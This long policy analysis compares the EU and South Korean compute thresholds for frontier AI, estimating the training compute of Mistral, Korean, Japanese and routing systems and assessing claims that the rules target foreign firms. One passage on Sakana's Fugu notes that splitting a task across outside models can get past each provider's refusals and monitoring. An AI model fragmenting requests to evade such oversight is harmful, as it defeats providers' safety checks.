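The frontier rules probably don't apply to Rakuten's model. Its total training compute would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, whether Rakuten repeated DeepSeek's training or lightly modified DeepSeek's model.

Other Japanese developers also build on foreign models. *Japan's enterprises and startups adopt Nvidia open models for specialized AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that companies and research institutions were adapting Nvidia's Nemotron models. Swallow LLM (2026), a Japanese research project, builds one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

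The derived model with the most training compute may be shisa-v2-llama3.1-405b, which Rakuten listed among its competitors in December. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Training a dense model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so its training compute was more than three times the EU threshold before any adaptation to Japanese.

To pass the one-third test, the developer would have had to add about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $17 million to $34 million. It almost certainly added far less, so any frontier duties would remain with Meta.

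### Systems that route requests among frontier models

A company can also build on foreign models without downloading or changing them. Sakana AI sells Fugu as a single model. According to the *Sakana Fugu* launch announcement, Fugu either answers a request itself or divides the work among several outside models, then checks and combines their answers. In TRINITY, one of the two research projects behind Fugu, a small coordinating model assigns other models to analyze a problem, do the work or verify the result.

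In Sakana's own results, the combined system can beat each of the models it combines. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* compares Fugu Ultra, the stronger version, with Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5 on eleven benchmarks. Fugu Ultra beat all three on seven, tied for the top score on one and trailed the best of them on three. It scored 73.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 69.2 for the best of the others, but led by only 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the capability therefore seems to come from the outside models, and Fugu adds a few points.

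Fugu's own training compute is almost certainly below 10^25 FLOP. Sakana AI hasn't published Fugu's size, but its *Sakana Fugu* beta announcement describes it as a small language model. The company also expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating an updated version whenever a new frontier model comes out. Performing 10^25 operations in that time would require about 21,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

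If Sakana trains Fugu on text that the outside models generate, the EU might count the compute used to generate this synthetic data, but that is unlikely to change the result. Assuming those models have 100 billion active parameters, they would have to generate 50 trillion tokens to use 10^25 FLOP. At Fugu Ultra's standard output price of $30 per million tokens, that much text would cost $1.5 billion.

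A system can perform at the frontier even if its developer uses far less compute than the thresholds. In the EU, the compute used to train the outside models probably doesn't count toward Fugu's total, because the test applies to each model separately and Fugu contains none of their parameters.

The EU's frontier duties then fall on the companies that trained the outside models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the original developer keeps the duties for its model, and the company that builds it into a product takes on the duties for AI systems. This does not apply if the original developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

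This division leaves nobody with a frontier duty to assess the combined system. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can each test their own model and monitor how customers use it, but each may see only part of a task that Fugu has split up. Any of them might accept a harmless-looking part of a request that it would refuse if it saw the whole. The Commission could address this by designating Fugu as a model with systemic risk, since Fugu is itself a language model and designation doesn't require 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have to decide whether capabilities that Fugu gets by calling other models count as Fugu's own.

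South Korea's test might cover such a product more easily because it applies to systems. If the outside models counted as part of the system, Fugu could meet the first condition as soon as one of them had used 10^26 FLOP in training, even though Sakana didn't train those models and may not know how much compute they took. It isn't clear that the ministry would treat a model that Fugu reaches over the internet as part of Sakana's system.

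Sakana's Fugu was not available in the EU in July 2026, so whether the EU's frontier AI rules applied to Sakana was still a hypothetical question. The company said it was working to comply with data protection law and other EU rules.

Sakana presents Fugu as protection against losing access to any one supplier, citing the American export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. But the three outside models in its launch comparison all came from American companies, so wider American controls could have cut off all three. Sakana plans to add open models and its own models to Fugu.

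## Which foreign models meet the same tests, and whether the rules are aimed at them

American companies made most of the models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the only two that Epoch AI's 2025 list puts above the South Korean threshold of 10^26. In practice, the EU's frontier rules apply mostly to foreign developers, and South Korea's apply only to them. This doesn't show that either government wrote its rules to target foreign companies. South Korea could have set its threshold at the EU's level, which would have covered many more American models and still no Korean ones.

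### Models by country

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. American companies made 26 of them, Chinese companies four, Mistral two and the Saudi oil company Aramco one. None comes from South Korea or Japan. OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five) account for more than half the list.

The American share rises with the threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of the models, all from OpenAI or Google, so the table counts those only in the first column.

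| Country | 10^25 FLOP or more | 3 × 10^25 or more | 5 × 10^25 or more | 10^26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea and Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column matters because many of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates the most reliable records in its model database as accurate within a factor of three, and the least reliable within a factor of thirty. If every estimate on the list were three times too high, only the twelve models in that column would still reach the EU threshold. The only non-American one is GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

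The American share of the list is even larger when measured by compute rather than by number of models. The 25 models with compute figures total about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and American companies used about 90% of that. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, accounts for 37% of the total.

The list probably understates the number of Chinese models, because Epoch AI couldn't rule out that two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, were above the threshold. The list also counts a base model and all the versions built on it as one, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appears once however many developers have adapted it. Epoch AI is less likely to have missed a Korean or Japanese model. It checked leaderboards that focus on China and mentions none for Korea or Japan, but no Korean or Japanese model with enough public information for an estimate is estimated to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

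Updating the list for the EU, South Korea and Japan adds one probable entry, Mistral Large 4. The data for other countries is less precise. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Because the chart adds up compute, a few very large American runs can dominate it, and it doesn't show how many models exceed either threshold.

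More than two models have probably passed 10^26 FLOP by now. The American companies have released several generations of models since Epoch AI compiled the list, and some of their 2025 models were already near the Korean threshold. But these companies rarely publish the data needed to estimate training compute, so any exact count for late 2026 would be a guess.

The leading Chinese open models are easier to classify, at least against the Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Of those Motif compared with its own model, the ones whose size is public have at most about 53 billion active parameters. A model of that size would need about 315 trillion training tokens to reach the Korean threshold, but only a tenth of that to reach the EU threshold, which is a large but possible amount.

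### The Korean ministry and Grok-3

At a briefing on the draft decree in September 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said that no model in Korea or abroad met the 10^26 standard, though it expected such models soon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. On the day the Act took effect in January 2026, Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government still believed no existing model anywhere met the criteria.

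Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, which it released in February 2025. Epoch AI grades the estimate as high-precision and bases it on the training time, the available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk. For Grok-3 to fall below the Korean threshold, the estimate would have to be 4.6 times too high, which is a larger error than the factor of two allowed earlier for a hardware estimate or the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best records.

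Claude Opus 4 is a weaker counterexample because Epoch AI's estimate for it, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative. Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

The two other conditions in the Korean test, on cutting-edge technology and on risk to fundamental rights, could explain the January statement. BSA quotes the draft wording of the technology condition, which compares a system with the AI technology in use at the time. By January 2026, Grok-3 was almost a year old and might no longer have counted as cutting-edge. But xAI had newer models by then, and the same argument wouldn't apply to those.

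xAI also probably can't avoid the rules by arguing that Grok doesn't meet the risk condition. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Lee (2026) notes that in January 2026 Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. A system that can do this to anyone's photograph would seem to threaten fundamental rights on a wide scale. However, Lee doesn't connect the incident to a particular version of Grok, and thinks the Act would have required only a watermark on the images.

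Neither condition explains the September statement, which The Asia Business Daily reports as a comparison with the compute figure alone. The ministry most likely relied on what developers had disclosed. An official might reasonably refuse to impose a legal duty based on an outside estimate. Still, the public evidence supports only the claim that no developer has reported a model that meets the standard, not the stronger claim that no model meets it.

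The ministry may also have been cautious about naming a company. Naming xAI would have made an American company the first, and perhaps the only, developer in the world subject to Article 32, when American trade associations were already objecting to the draft. The ministry also had little to gain from naming a company during the grace period. This explanation is plausible, but nothing the ministry has said publicly confirms it.

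The ministry uses Epoch AI's judgements when they suit it, so distrust of the institute is a poor explanation. In August 2026, the ministry announced that Epoch AI had put the models from all four teams in the national competition on its "notable" list, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). A model can qualify for that list by being widely used or highly cited, by improving on the best benchmark result, or by costing more than $1 million to develop, so the list isn't a measure of compute.

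The ministry doesn't seem to have named a qualifying model since January. In September 2026 it was revising its guidelines, but the revision concerned high-impact AI, as Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reported. A qualifying developer sends its results to the minister, so it could be complying without any public announcement.

### What moving the thresholds would change

The table compares the homegrown models with different thresholds, using the estimates from the earlier sections, to show how much the result depends on the number each government chose. A model counts as too close to call if its best estimate is within 30% of the threshold, unless training left out of the estimate would probably push it over.

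| Threshold | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP: probably above | Mistral Large, Large 2, Large 3, Large 4 | EXAONE 4.0, K-EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K1, A.X K2, Solar Open 2, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Sarashina2-8x70B, Sarashina mini, PLaMo 3 teacher, LLM-jp-3 172B, NICT 208B |
| 10^24 FLOP: too close to call | None | Solar Open 1, Motif 3, HyperCLOVA X THINK | Sarashina2-70B, PLaMo-100B |
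| 10^25 FLOP: probably above | Large 2, Large 4 | None | None |
| 10^25 FLOP: too close to call | Mistral Large | None | None |
| 10^26 FLOP | None | None | None |

Mistral Medium 3.5, Naver's HCX-L and SoftBank's Sarashina3 series are missing because there is too little information to estimate their compute. HCX-L is probably above 10^24 FLOP. If it has 82 billion parameters, like its predecessor, it would have crossed that threshold after only 2 trillion training tokens. PLaMo 3 31B and Naver's SEED 14B Think would cross it only if the compute used to train a larger parent model counts.

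A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover at least one model each from LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, and possibly Motif's. It would also cover public research projects such as LLM-jp. A threshold of 10^25 would exclude all of these, leaving only Mistral.

Even if every estimate were doubled, all the Korean models would remain far below South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The EU result is more sensitive to errors in the estimates. Doubling them would put Mistral Large 3, and possibly K-EXAONE 2.0, above the 10^25 threshold. Halving them would put Large 4 below it and leave Large 2 too close to the threshold to classify.

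The gap between the EU and Korean thresholds makes no difference to Korean companies today, because every Korean model with a compute estimate is at or below about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under both thresholds. The gap matters much more to foreign companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list are all foreign to Korea, and if their developers offered them there, all 33 would meet Korea's first condition at the EU's threshold. At Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only two would, plus any of the eight models without compute figures that are large enough.

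In the EU, by contrast, the threshold affects a European company, Mistral. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude Mistral's models and leave only American ones above it, at least among those on Epoch AI's list. European politicians who want to raise the threshold to help European companies would also make the rule fall more unevenly on American companies.

So far the burden on foreign companies in South Korea is mostly potential, since the ministry says nobody qualifies and has suspended fines. Other parts of the Act already affect Korean companies, because the labelling duties and the rules on high-impact AI apply to businesses of any size. Lee cites a December 2025 survey by the Korean group Startup Alliance in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups said they did not feel ready to comply.

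### Whether South Korea designed its threshold for foreign models

The ministry says the number came from the United States, and The Asia Business Daily reports that it reflects an American national security memorandum. If the ministry borrowed the number, it didn't calculate it to catch American companies. But the ministry could also have used the EU's 10^25, and it chose the more lenient of the two foreign precedents.

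That choice does not fit well with a plan to burden American companies. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have served protectionism better, because South Korea could have covered dozens of American models and no Korean ones, and cited the EU as precedent.

When the ministry published the draft in September 2025, the national competition had just begun, and nobody knew how much compute the later rounds would use. The threshold of 10^26 was ten times the EU's, which gave the Korean teams more room to grow before being regulated. The ministry also had a conflict of interest, because it funds the competition and sets the threshold that determines whether the winners will be regulated.

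This reading is more plausible because the ministry's mandate under the Act includes supporting AI companies, which gives it a reason to spare them safety duties. Jie reports that the ministry sees the law as meant primarily to foster the domestic AI sector. According to Lee, lawmakers say that 80–90% of it concerns promotion. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists support measures that include research funding, data infrastructure, industrial clusters and help for start-ups.

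Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, made a different criticism in an opinion piece for IAPP, arguing that the ministry set the threshold so high that very few models would ever meet it. Min thought the government also showed its priorities by renaming the National AI Committee the National AI *Strategy* Committee, which moved the emphasis from oversight to growth.

If Min is right, the ministry wanted to regulate as few companies as possible, wherever they came from, and the foreign models above the threshold are those that no plausible threshold would have excluded. This fits the evidence better than deliberate discrimination does, because it explains why the ministry preferred the higher threshold, added two more conditions, and then said that even Grok-3's generation of models didn't qualify. Min's argument is weakest in its use of the word "ever", since developers keep increasing their training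 compute and the ministry itself expected qualifying models soon.

South Korea's ambitions may also bring its own companies under Article 32. In October 2026, the government said it would split the national project into two tracks, one of them for building a model at the world's top level. Electronic Times' *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (2026) reports that the new goal is to surpass the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. If the project produces a model far enough beyond those, the ministry that funded it will have to apply Article 32 to it.

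The case that the rules deliberately target foreign models is even weaker in the EU. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in 2023, partly because they feared the rules would hurt companies such as Mistral. They would have had little reason to object to rules that applied only to foreign companies.

### Nationality in the text of the law

Article 32 applies to AI business operators and does not mention where they come from. The Act's definition covers any corporation, organisation, individual or state agency that develops AI or offers products and services based on it. A Korean company that trained a system with 10^26 FLOP would face the same three-part test and the same duties as xAI. The EU's rules are equally neutral about where a developer comes from.

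Article 36 does make a distinction. It requires some foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative, who deals with the ministry on compliance. The duty applies to companies with no address or office in Korea that meet at least one of these conditions, as the International Trade Administration lists them:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
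- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation.

None of these conditions involves training compute. A foreign company whose models are all far below 10^24 FLOP could need a representative because it has many Korean users, while a Korean company would not need one even if it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. Article 36 therefore treats some foreign companies differently, but that isn't evidence that the compute threshold does.

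Appointing a representative is also a fairly light duty. A Korean law firm can serve as the representative, according to The Asia Business Daily, and foreign internet companies already face similar requirements under Korea's network and data protection laws. The newspaper's headline says that OpenAI and Google must appoint one, but the International Trade Administration's wording exempts companies with an office in Korea. Failing to appoint a representative can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, the same maximum as for disobeying an order under Article 32.

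The distinction exists for a practical reason, which is that the ministry can deliver an order to a Korean company at its own address. Under a comparable rule in the EU's AI Act, most providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of their revenue or number of users.

### The objections from industry

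Three organisations based in the United States or with many American members objected to the draft Korean rules, but only one, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, claimed that the threshold discriminates. CCIA said in its comments that the threshold risked covering US companies disproportionately while leaving out their Korean and Chinese competitors. It argued that this could conflict with South Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under KORUS, its free trade agreement with the United States.

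CCIA is right about the effect. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model it considers comparable to those Korea would regulate. By the earlier estimate, training it took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the Korean threshold. The largest estimate for a Chinese model on Epoch AI's list is for GLM-4-Plus, at about a third of the threshold.

Under the WTO's agreement on services, a country can breach its commitments even with a rule that treats everyone identically, if the rule shifts competition in favour of its own suppliers. The complaining government would have to show that the regulated and unregulated services are alike and that the rule puts the foreign ones at a disadvantage, because a lopsided effect alone would not prove a breach.

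Whether the services are alike depends on how well training compute predicts capability. Regulating only models trained with 10^26 FLOP looks arbitrary if models trained with 10^24 FLOP can do much the same things. But if the larger models are more capable and therefore riskier, the ministry has a reason for the distinction unrelated to nationality. Motif 3's results give CCIA some support, though compute still seems to matter when the difference is tenfold or more.

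CCIA weakens the claim of a disadvantage in its own filing, where it describes the duties under the threshold as "not onerous" and in line with what companies already do voluntarily. A company that already assesses its models' risks would mainly have to send its results to the ministry. It might still suffer competitively if, for example, Korean customers took the designation as a sign of danger, but CCIA doesn't make that argument.

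CCIA wants South Korea to drop the compute threshold and assess risk by capability, but this would not remove the imbalance either. A capability test might cover strong Chinese models that the present rule misses, but it would still reach the leading American models before the Korean ones. Lowering the compute threshold to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP or less would address the DeepSeek example more directly. It would also cover K-EXAONE 2.0 and probably many more of the models that CCIA's members train.

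CCIA's other objections to the threshold do not concern nationality. It argued that applying the test to systems would force a developer to reassess the same risks for each product built on one model. It asked the ministry to regulate only base models, exclude fine-tuned versions, and review the threshold regularly.

BSA asked for some of the same changes in December 2025 without alleging discrimination. It pointed out that a single language model may be part of hundreds of systems, from translation tools to chatbots. It also argued that training compute doesn't correspond directly to risk and that companies, especially small ones, have difficulty planning around a threshold the government must keep revising. If the threshold stayed, BSA wanted the rules to let companies prove that a model poses no serious risk, much as the EU's rebuttal procedure does.

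That last request has some merit, because Korea's two additional conditions give a company grounds for exemption and BSA saw no procedure in the draft for presenting the evidence.

BSA wants the 1 trillion won revenue condition for appointing a domestic representative to count only sales to Korean users, because otherwise a foreign company with large sales worldwide and almost none in Korea would have to appoint one. This criticism is fair. The other two conditions, which BSA would leave in place, already cover companies with many Korean users or substantial AI revenue.

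The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also kept the two issues apart. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, its paper, argues against the threshold on technical grounds. Compute measures the resources that went into a model, not how people use it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits language models could miss a powerful vision model. A small amount of fine-tuning can also greatly increase a model's impact. ITIF would replace the threshold with tests of deployed systems by Korea's AI Safety Institute.

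Testing after release would catch problems that can't be predicted from compute, but it gives up the threshold's main advantage, which is that it can impose duties before anyone has been harmed. This is possible because a developer can work out its training compute before a model exists. The two approaches would work together, with the institute using compute to choose which models to examine first.

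ITIF does accuse the Act of singling out foreign companies, but its objection is to Article 36, which requires some of them to appoint a representative. ITIF argues that risk should trigger oversight wherever a company is based, and that holding only foreign companies to stricter rules leaves a loophole for domestic ones. This overstates what the article does. A representative gives the ministry someone to contact and does not add to the safety standards that a foreign company's AI must meet. Min reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the article's conditions spare all but the largest foreign companies.

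The ministry gave the industry groups some of what they wanted. CCIA had asked for a moratorium on enforcement, preferably for a year. In September 2025, the ministry planned to suspend only fines and keep the power to investigate and issue corrective orders. By January 2026, it had said it would generally hold off on investigations as well. CCIA had also asked the ministry to write all three conditions into the decree instead of leaving two of them to a lower-level document. Shin & Kim's account of the final decree includes all three.

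The ministry did not change the main points, so the final rules still use the 10^26 FLOP threshold and still apply to systems. It has generally defended the rules as modest and in line with those of other countries. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the ministry was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", according to Jie. This defence works better against the charge of overregulation than against the charge of discrimination, because a rule can follow an international pattern and still favour domestic companies.

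Only a government can bring a case at the WTO, so CCIA's argument has legal force only if the US government takes it up. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration does not make this complaint in its guide to the Act. It calls the Korean rules flexible and the market attractive, and tells American companies that their most immediate problem is likely to be the transparency rules, which apply to generative AI regardless of training compute.

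## How soon planned domestic computing clusters could cross the thresholds

Mistral, Naver and SoftBank each have enough chips to train a model past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month or less. Among homegrown clusters with a well-documented chip count, only Mistral's new one near Paris could reach the Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a training run of normal length. Mistral would have to use nearly all of the cluster for one model for about three months. The EU or Korea could change its threshold before that happens.

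### Crossing times

Dividing a threshold by a cluster's effective speed gives the time the cluster needs to reach it. For Mistral's 13,800 chips:

10^26 ÷ (13,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.2 million seconds, or 84 days

The table assumes 40% utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic and a single model using every chip without interruption. Utilisation is the weakest of these assumptions. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a range of 20–60% for the largest training runs. Across that range, Mistral's 84 days would become 56 to 168 days.

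| Cluster | Chips | Status | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, chips used for Large 4 | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | In use | 30 days | 10 months |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | 13,800 GB300 | Due in the second quarter of 2026 | 8 days | 84 days |
| Naver | 4,000 B200 | In use | 32 days | 10½ months |
| SoftBank | Over 4,000 Blackwell | In use | About 32 days | About 10½ months |
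| Korean competition, first-round pool | About 3,000 H100 equivalents, for three teams | Used in the first round | 98 days | 2.7 years |
| SK Telecom, chips used for A.X K2 | 512 B200 | Used in 2026 | 8 months | 6.9 years |
| Samsung | Over 50,000, type unknown | Reported plan, no date | 2 days | 23 days |

The Samsung row assumes chips as fast as Mistral's.

#### Mistral

There is good evidence that Mistral ordered the 13,800 chips. Linklaters, which advised the seven banks that lent Mistral $830 million, and Gide, which advised Mistral, both give that number.

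It is less certain that all of them are running. Linklaters expected the site to start operating in the second quarter of 2026. In late May, W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) described it as an existing training site. But around the same time, NVIDIA wrote that Mistral was still building the 44-megawatt data centre, and that Mistral's first deployment was already operating with 18,000 GB200 systems. The 18,000 figure may be the number Mistral planned in 2025, or it may describe other chips. If it means 18,000 GPUs, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 64 days.

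Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030. With as many chips per megawatt as at Bruyères-le-Châtel, 200 megawatts would power about 63,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in 18 days. A gigawatt would cut that to four days. Mistral has raised some of the money, including a €3 billion funding round for training compute and infrastructure, according to Stegmüller's *Mistral AI*. But almost none of the gigawatt existed in August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026).

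#### South Korea and Japan

The number of chips now available to LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, the three companies left in the Korean competition, doesn't seem to be public. To reach 10^26 FLOP within a six-month round, one team would have to run about 7,000 B200s at 40% utilisation, almost fourteen times as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K2. The government originally planned to help two winners scale up during 2027, so that is probably the earliest year a state-backed model could reach 10^26 FLOP.

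The Samsung figure is much weaker evidence than the Mistral one. Kan and colleagues write only that Samsung "reportedly" plans an AI factory with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs. It isn't clear when the chips would arrive or whether Samsung would use them to train a large language model.

Korean companies have announced far larger sites. In July 2026 South Korea announced investments of $919 billion, meant to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029. As part of this, SK Group has committed to 2 gigawatts of Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, and Naver to 200 megawatts. Even if Rubin chips performed no more operations per megawatt than Mistral's chips, Naver's could perform 10^26 operations in 18 days and SK's in less than two days. Kan and colleagues call the schedule aggressive but achievable.

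Without chip counts, we can't estimate when SoftBank's planned data centres could cross the thresholds, but the public funding for Noetra, the national model company SoftBank leads, indicates what size of training run Noetra could afford. A run at 10^26 FLOP on rented B200s would cost about $120 million by the earlier calculation, or about 5% of the $2.6 billion that Japan's economy ministry has budgeted for the first year.

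### Why a large cluster may not produce a model above the threshold

Mistral bought the Bruyères-le-Châtel chips partly for others to use. Linklaters says the site will train both Mistral's and customers' models and run finished models for users. According to Gide, some of the capacity will go to Nvidia.

Mistral is also selling capacity it hasn't built yet. Five companies, including the chip equipment maker ASML and the shipping group CMA CGM, have committed to buy computing from it for about five years with no early exit. Microsoft has committed billions of dollars to expanding its own AI capacity in Europe as part of a wider deal with Mistral, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. In South Korea, Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic or OpenAI to buy much of the new capacity. The largest models that depend on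 Korean data centres may therefore be American.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips for about two months. If it trained its next model on all 13,800 chips for the same time, at the 30% utilisation assumed for Large 4, the training run would use 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than five times the EU threshold but about half the Korean one.

The supply of training text is another obstacle. A model with Large 4's 49 billion active parameters would need 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. With a more realistic 30 trillion tokens, it would need about 560 billion active parameters, and generating each word would take about eleven times as much computation as with Large 4. A company that competes on price has good reason to train a smaller model. The newest models from the three Korean finalists have between 15 and 37 billion active parameters.

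Epoch AI doubts that a data shortage will stop training runs from growing before 2030, partly because developers can train on text that AI models write. It expects power and chip manufacturing to be tighter limits. Reinforcement learning also produces its own text, and Mistral reports that its gains from this kind of training show "no signs of saturation". Still, bringing Large 4 from its estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^26 would take about 220 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning.

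### What developers have announced about their next models

Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models would follow Large 4 and that the company was expanding its training capacity. Mistral also plans to use Large 4 as the base for specialised and optimised models. Large 4's training compute would count towards the total for any version that keeps its parameters, so such a version would probably be above the EU threshold from the start. A small model trained only to imitate Large 4 might be well below the threshold because of the exclusion for "parent" models.

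Naver plans for its next HyperCLOVA X to have about 500 billion total parameters, and Noetra plans to start with a reasoning model. Neither company seems to have announced the number of active parameters or training tokens, so the models' training compute can't be predicted.

The three Korean finalists' plans depend partly on the government, which has been rethinking the competition. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha Jung-woo, a former Naver executive who now helps lead the presidential council on AI strategy, wanted to review whether the project was still viable and suggested that a new frontier model project might replace it. His reason was that the United States could again restrict access to the best American models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. The October plan to aim one track of the project at the world's top level is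 consistent with Ha's suggestion and makes a much larger Korean training run more likely.

### How many models will exceed the thresholds

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predict that a fixed compute threshold will soon cover many models. Both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from the total compute used for AI worldwide, which it expects to grow about fourfold a year, and divides the part used for training among large and small models in the same proportions as in the past. Epoch AI starts from the largest training run, estimating its size from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that the sizes of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as they have been since 2010.

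| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2026 | | 10 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2028 | | 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. Their forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are about a year apart.

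Epoch AI's 2025 list has two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP and eight without compute figures, so between two and ten models were above that threshold in mid-2025. The forecast of ten by the start of 2026 was therefore quite possible, but developers publish too little to confirm it or to check the forecast of 30 for the start of 2027.

Neither forecast gives the number of models the EU would regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never reach the EU market and that some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify a large model could add to the number. Even half of the 165 models forecast for 2028 would be a lot of work for the Commission's 36-person evaluation unit.

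### What the Joint Research Centre study recommends

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study published by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can examine each one properly. They are outside experts, and the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

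They acknowledge that, because training methods keep improving, a regulator who wanted to catch every model with a given capability would instead have to keep lowering the threshold. They recommend against this, and note that the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

The study suggests reviewing the figure twice a year. It also describes a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning's forecast supports that idea, since such a threshold would cover a fairly steady number of new models, a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. But developers would find it harder to plan. Using Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2025. If the largest runs then kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's central forecast, it would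 have passed 10^26 by about August.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators keep a database of large clusters and their owners, to help find companies that might have trained a large model without declaring it. Mistral's site near Paris would be an obvious entry. As the crossing times show, though, regulators couldn't tell from such a list whether a company had exceeded the threshold, only whether it could have.

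### How each government could change its threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without a new law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. An objection from either blocks the change.

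South Korea's threshold is in the enforcement decree, so the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly. The ministry would publish a draft for comment, normally for at least 40 days. After legal review, the cabinet and the president would have to approve it. The original decree took effect about four months after the September 2025 draft.

The EU compute threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026, and the Korean one was still 10^26 in mid-September. Either could be preparing an unannounced change. As Nam reports the August remarks, Ha described the difficulty of getting data centres approved as the obstacle to remove and didn't mention the compute threshold.

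### What a change would mean for Mistral and the Korean finalists

If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to any Mistral model with a compute estimate. Large 4 would need nearly seven times its estimated compute to reach the new threshold. Mistral would then have only the four basic duties, without the five extra ones, unless the Commission designated Large 4 separately. The most likely grounds for designation would be the model's strong results in cybersecurity.

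The exemption might not last long. A future Mistral model would cross the higher threshold if the company trained it on the whole Bruyères-le-Châtel cluster for about three months, or on 200 megawatts of similar chips for less than three weeks.

Lowering the Korean threshold to 10^25 FLOP would have no immediate effect on the three finalists, because all their current models are below that level too. LG would probably be the first to cross it. If LG builds its next model from K-EXAONE 2.0, as it built K-EXAONE 2.0 from the first K-EXAONE, the new model would start with an estimated 3.6 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. With the same number of active parameters, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on another 13 to 29 trillion tokens. A pool of 3,000 H100s could process them in four to nine weeks.

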